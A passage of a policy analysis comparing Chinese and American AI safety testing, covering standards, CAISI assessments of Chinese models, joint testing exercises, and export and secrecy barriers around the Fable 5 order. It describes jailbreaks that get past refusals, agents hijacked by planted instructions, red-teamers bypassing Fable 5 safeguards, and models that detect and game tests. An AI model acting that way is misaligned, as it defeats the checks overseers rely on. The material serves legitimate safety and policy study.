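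TC260 is also drafting a standard for ranking AI applications by risk. The July 2026 draft bases the ranking on where an application is used, what task it performs, and how capable and autonomous it is. The developer or operator then combines the likelihood of harm with its severity to place the application on one of five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major". If different risks point to different levels, the highest applies. China Briefing expects that regulators could later attach heavier filing or licensing duties to the upper levels. Because the draft grades applications, the same model could be low-risk in a homework helper and high-risk in a power station. This is sensible for most products, but it could miss a model that is dangerous wherever it is used.

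Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the authorities have started building a state-led benchmark for AI models. It addresses concerns that include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These are real problems, but quite different from the risk of bioweapons.

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to also require tests for catastrophic risks. Each frontier developer would have to maintain a frontier safety policy that commits it in advance to particular safeguards if its model crosses a stated threshold of dangerous ability. For example, a developer might promise to restrict access to any model that can give a novice real help with a pathogen. Zhang and colleagues argue that these requirements would fit China's existing emergency system, whose first two phases are prevention and early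 warning. They also argue that regulators showed they are willing to set capability-based standards by including numerical thresholds in GB/T 45654.

The fit with the emergency system is a good argument, since officials could use a structure they already know. The argument from the precedent of GB/T 45654 is weaker, because its tests measure how a chatbot responds to bad requests, while a dangerous-capability test measures how much harm the model could help cause if someone got past its refusals. This difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing. It is also much harder to decide how much help with a pathogen is too much than to count bad answers.

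On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of core technology for the country's most advanced large models. According to The Straits Times, the draft would cover models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), as well as models that rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. The final list was still open to comment, but exporters had to start registering the affected technologies at once, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The reported terms do not require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in China.

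The draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure may still have made some models safer. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker hacking abilities after the ban was proposed. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. Commercial caution could explain some of this, since the security company CrowdStrike had just reported that hackers were using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

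Broader legislation may follow. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the commission was speeding up work on laws and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that he also told developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities openly. So far this instruction, given at a briefing, is not a legal duty.

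### Who tests, and who speaks abroad

Companies and their contractors run most of the tests for a filing. State-linked institutes write the methods and run some tests themselves. The CAC's data and technology centre, where Wang Zhiwei works, helped draft Framework 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, has done work closer to a dangerous-capability test. In November 2025 it published an evaluation of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two as high-risk. Zhang and colleagues report that one of CAICT's concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code, a question American testers would recognise.

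The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, has gone furthest on severe risks. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise. The framework sets "yellow lines", which call for stronger protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can halt a model's development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. To measure how close a model is to that line, the framework recommends WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two public benchmarks from the United States. These tests reached China without any government agreement because their developers published them. The framework is voluntary, and the CAC does not require it for a filing.

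Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, also signed safety commitments in December 2024 that cover testing before release and throughout a model's life. Five more signatories joined a revised version in July 2025, which added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but has not published the results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese laboratories fear disclosing anything that might damage the reputations they are struggling to build abroad, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). American companies also have reputations to protect, but Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed break-ins by their own models during the summer.

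The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is supposed to represent Chinese AI safety work abroad. Chinese institutions launched it in February 2025 as their counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It convened the meeting that updated the companies' commitments.

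CnAISDA is a reasonable partner for discussing test methods, since several of China's best researchers on the subject work for its members, but it is a poor substitute for a government office. The CAC runs the filing system, and CnAISDA cannot require a company to hand over a model or take one offline. A foreign institute that gave CnAISDA an urgent warning would have to rely on a member to pass it to an official with authority. CAISI in the United States cannot compel companies either, but it is part of the government.

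### Content control and practical experience

China clearly has guardrails for public chatbots, although President Trump told CBS News in November 2026 that "China has no guardrails". A more serious criticism is that they mostly protect the Communist Party.

There is good evidence for that criticism. Sacks writes that the main purpose of the official review is to see whether models meet China's censorship requirements. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises an article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six risks from AI and put political security first. The test questions also support the criticism, but less strongly than the critics suggest. The system mainly covers content, and political censorship is only part of that. The minimum quotas add up to 1,130 questions, of which 150 cover the three plainly political risks and 450 cover discrimination alone.

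Other official work looks more familiar to Western safety researchers. Sacks points to a September report on frontier risks that is linked to the CAC. It covers attacks on energy and health systems and catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI, and it calls for evaluations before deployment. The second risk Chen named was cyberattack, and he cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a sign that AI had changed the balance.

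Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, agrees that the early rules were about controlling information. He argues that regulators then applied the same tools to other areas, such as labelling, companion chatbots and AI agents, and that other governments can learn from these tools without copying the politics. China has four years of experience with compulsory registration, testing, and technical standards that industry, academia and government write together. In his view, it gained this experience without dramatically slowing innovation.

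China's experience supports registration more strongly than testing. The Cyberspace Administration of China has had to decide which services must register, what a company must submit and when an update needs a new assessment. American officials would face the same questions if Congress passed the American AI Security Act. It is much harder to judge whether the Chinese tests find dangerous models, because the public lists contain only the services that passed. An outsider cannot tell how many failed, or whether the failures had anything to do with what an American laboratory would call safety.

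## Why a result from one system is hard to use in the other

Suppose a company in Singapore wants to offer its closed model to the public in both China and the United States. The model passes in China because an assessor finds that 93% of its answers are free of the 31 listed risks and that it refuses 96% of the questions it should. In the United States, the company volunteers the model for the classified cyber benchmark, and it does well enough at hacking for the NSA director to designate it a covered frontier model.

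Both results can be correct, because they have almost nothing in common.

| What an official might want to know | What the Chinese result shows | What the US result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does it produce content that is illegal in China? | Seldom, on the company's own questions | Nothing |
| Does it refuse openly harmful requests? | Usually, for at least 17 of the 31 risks | Nothing |
| How good is it at hacking? | Nothing | Better than a classified threshold |
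| Could it help someone make a biological weapon? | Nothing | Nothing |

An American official told only that the model had "passed" in China would learn nothing about its hacking ability, and a Chinese official told that it was "covered" could not predict what it would say about Taiwan.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, shows how far a model's refusals and abilities can diverge. CAISSI, then called CAISI, reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a public "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get past refusals. The testers then gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack, without mentioning any bad purpose, and it refused none of them. A test made up of openly harmful questions would have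 recorded the model's refusals but missed its compliance with the Chrome tasks.

Sometimes the two systems measure the same behaviour but judge it in opposite ways. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The model agreed with about 26% of them when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI treats a high score as a sign of censorship, while the Chinese standard treats content that harms the "national image" as a failure. A developer could not satisfy both by improving the model, and agreeing on a test procedure would not resolve the conflict.

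Even the word "safety" causes confusion, because the Chinese term *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". GB/T 45654, China's main testing standard, uses "security" in its own English title, but the translators at Georgetown chose "safety" because the text is mostly about accidents and unforeseen problems, according to a translator's note in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China document. An American who expected a security standard would look for protection against attackers and find mostly rules about content.

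### The margin around a pass mark

A model's score on a sample of questions is an estimate of how it would do on all similar questions. If a model refuses a share *p* of *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that refuses 95% of 500 questions, the margin is about 1.9 percentage points, so its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 97%. With the Chinese standard's minimum sample of 300, the margin widens to about 2.5 points.

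The number of test attempts matters most for models near the pass mark. A model with a true refusal rate of 94% has slightly more than a one-in-four chance of reaching a 95% pass mark on a sample of 300 questions. If the company could test it three times with fresh questions and report the best result, the chance of passing would be better than even. A foreign reader who sees only "pass" cannot tell how many attempts the company made.

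American tests have the same problem. CAISI's set of malicious hacking requests has only 30 questions, so the score of a model that complied with half of them would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The test can distinguish a model that nearly always refuses from one that nearly always complies, but it can't rank two models that fall in between.

The formula also assumes that the questions are a random sample of what people will ask. Each Chinese company writes its own questions, and real users or attackers may ask quite different ones. Adding more questions of the same kind shrinks the margin of error but doesn't correct for this mismatch.

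### The same test in three laboratories

Even if both countries agreed on the test questions, they could get different scores. The best evidence comes from three joint exercises by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies that does not include China.

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on benchmarks that included GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that Singapore first got a score of 89.9%, while Britain got 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams shared their code and output logs and reviewed the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how the software extracted the answer from the model's text and how much text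 it let the model write. After correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The second test, SQuAD 2.0, measures reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in America's. This time the scores differed because of the instructions given to the model, not because anyone had made a mistake. The Americans had asked it to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining their instructions, while the others had given it basic ones. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore.

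A tester who wants to know what a model can do at its best should refine the instructions carefully, as a determined attacker would. Basic instructions are better for measuring everyday use because they are closer to what an ordinary user would type. The score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which the tester wanted to measure.

The effects are much larger with newer models and tests. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on ARC-AGI-3, its test of how well a model copes with unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features OpenAI had designed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3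 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on which of three scoring rules it used. A regulator that stopped models above a threshold of 40 hours would clear this one under the first rule and stop it under the other two.

CAISI's own results vary too. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on maths tests when the testers left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. On ExploitBench, the Chrome test, it scored 21.4% in CAISI's report on the model but 24.4% in CAISI's later comparison with another Chinese model. The difference is small, but it is more than three times the standard error in the first report.

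### Languages, graders and broken machines

The institutes' first exercise also tested Llama in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, which looked more closely at language and compared automated graders with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

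The third joint testing exercise was the largest and covered AI agents, with about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools (such as email) in nine languages, including Mandarin. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out what counted as safe. If a user asked for something harmful, the agent had to refuse, and doing even part of the task was a failure. If a user asked for something innocent but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal data, the agent had to ignore the instruction. Refusing the innocent task was also a failure. Another laboratory might reasonably count that refusal as safe, and would then report a higher pass rate from the same transcripts.

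English had only a slight advantage overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, and did worse than other languages in some categories. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, according to the *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the best rates were about 99%. The comparison is rough because the models and topics differed. It still suggests that good scores on conversational tests, such as the Chinese standard's tests of answers and refusals, are a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave once it can send emails and move money.

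Human reviewers disagreed with one automated grader in about 23% of cases and with the other in about 28%. In most languages, the automated graders were more lenient than the reviewers because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. With errors that frequent, a 95% pass mark from an automated grader means very little. The Chinese standard is partly protected from this problem because it requires human checks as well as automated ones.

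In the hacking part of the exercise, between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed had involved faults in the virtual machines where the test ran. The models could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults probably caused some of the failures. Doubling the amount of text that a model could process before the testers stopped it, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes. Stronger models might have benefited more from the higher limit, and a limit that is too low would make them look less dangerous than they are.

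Some models can also detect that they are being tested. A Singapore-based laboratory found that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to doing so nearly as often as American models, according to the South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026). DeepSeek's V4 Pro produced reasoning that described one scenario as probably fictional. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, a laboratory with more realistic tests will get a worse result, which may be more accurate.

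The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and no Chinese institute took part in any of the exercises. When Singapore's maths score looked wrong, the three institutes found the reason by exchanging code and transcripts. American and Chinese government testers have no routine for such exchanges, so a disagreement between them would probably look like bad faith long before anyone traced it to a faulty setting.

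### How the United States tests Chinese models

Without joint tests, the United States has examined Chinese models on its own, and occasionally with Britain. These are the main published assessments.

| Date | Chinese model | What testers measured | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Performance, cost, security, political content and adoption | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
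| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Performance, political content and adoption | Best Chinese model so far, but behind leading US models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Performance and cost | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Performance, security and safeguards | Probably the best open-weight model, with mixed safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking ability and safeguards | Well behind leading US models in hacking |

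The last two appeared after the reported halt to publication in June, which therefore either took effect later than reported or had exceptions.

CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek study compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. CAISI published these findings with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called the study an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates".

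That presentation made the security findings easier for a Chinese reader to dismiss. A developer in Hangzhou should care that one jailbreak defeats its model 94% of the time, but it has no reason to accept the US government's judgement of its politics. CAISI could easily have published the two results in separate reports. Its own text was more careful than the minister's. According to MeriTalk, CAISI denied that the study showed any model's superiority "on any specific task or in general" and acknowledged that its measurements had methodological limitations.

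The 2026 assessments are drier and explain their method better. CAISI combines results from many tests using item response theory, a technique from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, as it would for students and exam questions. The probability of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance of success. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale like chess ratings.

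On this scale, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. V4's overall level was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

A single number per model leaves out differences between subjects. V4 almost matched the best American models in maths, scoring 96 or 97% on all three tests. On a set of hacking challenges, CAISI estimated its score at 32% from a subset of the tasks, against 71% for GPT-5.5. "Eight months behind" is an average of almost no lag in maths and a large one in hacking. Someone worried about cyberattacks or choosing a maths tutor would need the result for that subject.

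In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 had performed as well as models only two months old. CAISI attributes the difference partly to its use of private tests. V4 scored 74% on a well-known public test of software repair, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5, but on CAISI's private programming test, PortBench, it scored 44% compared with 78%. V4's training data may have included questions from the public test. Or PortBench, in which models rewrite a program in a different language, may require skills that V4 lacks. DeepSeek cannot investigate either possibility without seeing the questions.

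### Criticisms of the American assessments

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argues that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. Britain's institute put the gap between open models and the leaders at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The British estimate compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but there is still a respectable source to cite for a growing, steady or shrinking gap.

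CAISI has a fair reply to the charge that it picked tests to suit its conclusion. It says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also gave its five subject areas equal weight and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly. These steps rule out the cruder ways of making a model look bad, but they don't show that the tests were the right ones. Two of the five areas were hacking and software engineering, where V4 was weak.

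CAISI has reported results favourable to Chinese models, which is better evidence of good faith. It found that V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and that none of the 31 publicly available attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2. By July 2026 the best Chinese agents were no longer easy to hijack, so a reader who relied only on the 2025 study would be misled about them.

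Another objection is that CAISI tested American closed models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, but ran the Chinese models as released. Switching safeguards off is a sensible way to estimate maximum ability, because a failure with them on might only reflect a filter. But as CAISI says, the results don't describe the products that the public can buy. CAISI also left the refusal training inside every model intact. This can't have lowered GLM-5.2's score on the ten ExploitBench tasks, because the model refused none of them, but refusals could have lowered a model's score on other tasks.

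UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Moonshot's hosting of the model restricted which tests the institutes could run, so its overall hacking score rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks. K3 scored 32%, against 76% for the leading American models, and never gained full control of the target. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. For a defender, that one complete attack outweighs the reassuring average, although nobody was defending the simulated network.

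In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". For example, a thousand ordinary questions might never set off a hidden trigger. The same is true of any model, including American ones, and when a model's weights are open, outsiders can at least keep examining it. But if officials take the finding seriously, even a good score from CAISI would not be enough to clear a Chinese model, and a good score from a Chinese laboratory would count for even less.

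### How China tests American models, and what it cannot see

Chinese institutions have published less about American models. The most substantial work is a July 2025 technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested Chinese and American models against the laboratory's yellow and red lines. The tests covered seven risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

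The report sorts models by how much danger they pose, whereas CAISI's best-known figure is how many months one country's models are behind. The danger classification is more useful to a safety engineer. But the report and CAISI use several of the same public tests, so a foreign laboratory with the underlying scores could convert some of the results from one form to the other.

CAICT, the state-linked institute that rated two code-writing models as high-risk, has run its safety benchmark since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) considers it the best of three Chinese evaluations at providing regular updates, partly because an industry alliance gets companies to take part. The 2026 round includes a measure of how autonomously AI can write code. The published results available in English mainly concern Chinese models.

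One reason for the imbalance is access. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and running it on its own servers. It needed no permission from Z.ai, and Z.ai could not watch the test or substitute a better-behaved model. Any laboratory with enough computing power could do the same. The strongest American models are closed, so an outsider can only send questions to the company's servers and read the answers. If the answer is a refusal, the tester can't easily tell whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or a filter has blocked it. CAISI got versions with those filters off through its cooperation with the companies, but no Chinese laboratory is known to have such an arrangement.

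American officials have direct evidence about the best Chinese open models, while Chinese officials depend heavily on what American companies and agencies choose to publish about American models. This also affects trust in the results, because Z.ai can rerun CAISI's public tests on its own model and contest the score, but OpenAI's Chinese competitors cannot rerun tests on GPT-6 Astra.

CAISI notes that its results from downloaded weights may not match those from Z.ai's own service, especially for security and safeguards, because a company can add filters around a model. The Chinese 90% pass mark is similar to CAISI's approach in that it applies to the model's direct output before any further processing. Other parts of the Chinese assessment cover the service that users see. A model could do badly in an American test of its weights and still be part of a reasonably safe Chinese product, but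 anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the product's protections.

The American advantage in access to the other country's models may shrink. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 a week after its release, before Moonshot had made the weights available, which limited the number of tests they could run. If other Chinese developers follow Alibaba in withholding the weights of their best models, the two countries will have more equal access to each other's models, but only because there will be less access overall.

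### Where the methods are converging

The laws differ greatly, but researchers in both countries increasingly use the same tests. The Shanghai laboratory's framework, for example, includes American biology benchmarks, and CAISI measures Chinese models partly with tests on which Chinese developers also report scores. One of these is GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, which CAISI can use to check its set-up against DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own figures. Public benchmarks are easy to train on and weak evidence of safety, but they work well for calibration. If two laboratories can't get the same score on a public test, they have little reason to compare scores on private ones.

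Shared testing software also helps. It doesn't standardize the instructions or grading, but it lets a second laboratory see what the first one chose. The institutes ran their first joint exercise on Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (no relation to the Chinese company), partly to see how well the two platforms worked together. CAISI later used Inspect to test DeepSeek and GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) reports that the institutes and industry representatives met in San Diego in December 2025 and reached a preliminary consensus on good practice for automated tests. China's absence matters less for published advice of this kind, because Chinese laboratories can read it.

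The two countries also increasingly agree on which dangers to test for. Zhang and colleagues find that the risks named in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, directly parallel those in China's national safety framework. Like New York's RAISE Act, SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess these dangers. The Chinese framework isn't binding, so the overlap is more in what officials worry about than in what companies have to do.

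The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. It also recommends that countries coordinate their tests so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and several European organisations. The document doesn't commit any government, and the listed contributors include no major American AI developer. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra show that a common test isn't enough to make results comparable. Reviewing a result requires the model version, the instructions, the limits and the transcripts, at least some of which are unavailable when a benchmark is private or classified.

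Sheehan thinks the two countries could exchange approaches to testing without first agreeing on rules, starting with dangers such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. He admits that working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. His rule of thumb is to share a technique that would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary, but it is hard to estimate the two percentages before sharing it. Where the risk looks too high, he suggests officials discuss their broader approach to testing and leave out the technical detail, though the errors found in the joint exercises were in that kind of detail.

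## When secrecy and export rules stop safety findings at the border

The obstacles to sharing AI safety findings between the United States and China are general laws on secrets, exports and data, which now cover some of what AI testers learn. Neither country specifically forbids sharing these findings. But an American tester who wanted to exchange code and transcripts with a Chinese laboratory, as the institutes did in their joint exercises, would first need legal advice.

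Suppose a tester at CAISSI finds a prompt that gets a closed American model to write a working attack on a web browser. She then finds that it also works on Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. She wants to tell Z.ai, which could then protect its own service and train its next model differently.

### How an American finding becomes unshareable

The American developer's confidentiality terms may stop a federal employee from sharing a safety finding abroad before any secrecy law does. Under Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, the government's access to covered models is subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements". Under the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can also go to prison for up to a year and must lose her job. The developer could give permission, but that would help a competitor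 and draw attention to a flaw in its own product.

She also has to find out whether her result is classified. Executive Order 13526, the general US order on classification since 2009, lets authorised officials classify information in eight categories if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The categories include the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems relating to national security. The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A private laboratory that independently made the same discovery could usually keep it unclassified, but CAISI is part of the government. If she found the prompt while running the classified cyber benchmark, her notes would probably have the same classification as the benchmark.

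Section 1.7(e) of the order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items, such as test results, if together they reveal something that the individual items do not. For example, a table of a hundred test scores could show roughly where the NSA has set its threshold, even though each score might reveal little on its own. The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, but nobody without a clearance can check whether they follow this rule.

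The Atomic Energy Act sets a stricter rule for nuclear weapons, treating data on their design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. A company that tests whether its model can help design a bomb could therefore get answers it may not lawfully show to its own foreign staff.

Export law applies even if the finding is unclassified. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover information as well as goods. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending an item out of the country "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second case a "deemed export". SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national physics laboratory, lists spoken exchanges and the reading of plans as possible releases. If the tester's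 colleague is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, explaining controlled technology to him counts as exporting it to China. The rules for military items go further and treat the release as an export to every country where he has ever held citizenship or is now a permanent resident, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

Most safety findings, such as a chatbot's refusal rate, are not on any export control list. But export rules also depend on the recipient. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025, and sending a listed company even ordinary unpublished technology generally requires a licence. Whether advice on fixing a chatbot counts as "technology" is debatable, and a cautious government lawyer would probably tell the tester not to send it.

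Publishing a finding can avoid the need for a licence, because the regulations do not cover unclassified technology that anyone can obtain freely (§ 734.7) or most research intended for publication (§ 734.8). If CAISSI allowed it, the tester could post her finding on a public website, where both Z.ai and criminals could read it. She might need a licence to email it privately to Z.ai, even though that would be much safer while the weakness remains unfixed.

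The regulations already partly address this problem. Since 2022 they have controlled some technology for developing hacking tools, but they exempt "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to whoever is responsible for fixing it. That closely describes what the tester wants to do. However, the drafters wrote the exemption with software flaws in mind, and it isn't clear that a prompt that defeats a model's training counts as one.

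### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department applied export law very broadly on 12 June 2026, when it restricted access to two versions of a model that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that a letter ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

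The letter did not explain the danger in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique exposed only routine defensive work and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese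 developer.

The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that this legal basis fit the order poorly. Commerce cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which concerns military-intelligence users from countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)).

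It is harder to say whether someone who types a prompt and reads the answer has received the model's technology. The user never sees the weights, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The government's best reply is that a rival can use distillation, sending a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing this. But Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

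*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June Commerce let listed American organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. A company had challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the withdrawal made a ruling on what counts as an export less likely. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule in force since 19 November formally removed model weights from the control list. Commerce can still impose controls by sending another letter.

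The order did affect safety researchers. It covered Anthropic's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein points out that barring them from the model could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test the safeguards before launch. On release day its red-team lead, Xander Davies, wrote that his colleagues had bypassed the safeguards for single questions within hours, and that after two more days of testing they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Neither Anthropic nor Commerce announced an exemption for foreign testers, so AISI's work on the live model presumably stopped. American government testers continued, and Anthropic says that CAISI (now CAISSI) examined the old and new safeguards and thought both extremely strong.

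Sharing within the United States therefore worked quite well. Amazon found a weakness, the government heard about it, Anthropic fixed it and CAISI checked the repair. Anthropic also promised to notify the US government quickly of serious safeguard failures in future. It made no similar promise to any other government, though it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination. Moonshot could learn from Anthropic's public account that Kimi K2.7 would write the same exploit, but not which prompt or vulnerability was involved.

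A company that reports a weakness in a competitor's or partner's model now also knows that the government may respond by shutting the model down for everyone. Some companies will report anyway, but others may handle the next weakness quietly, and the effect would be hard to measure.

### Britain loses access too

In September 2026 the White House sought to delay even an ally's access to new models, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give them to AISI until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which relays reporting by Politico, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended the request by saying the companies were American. Earlier that month Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving access to any organisation outside the United States.

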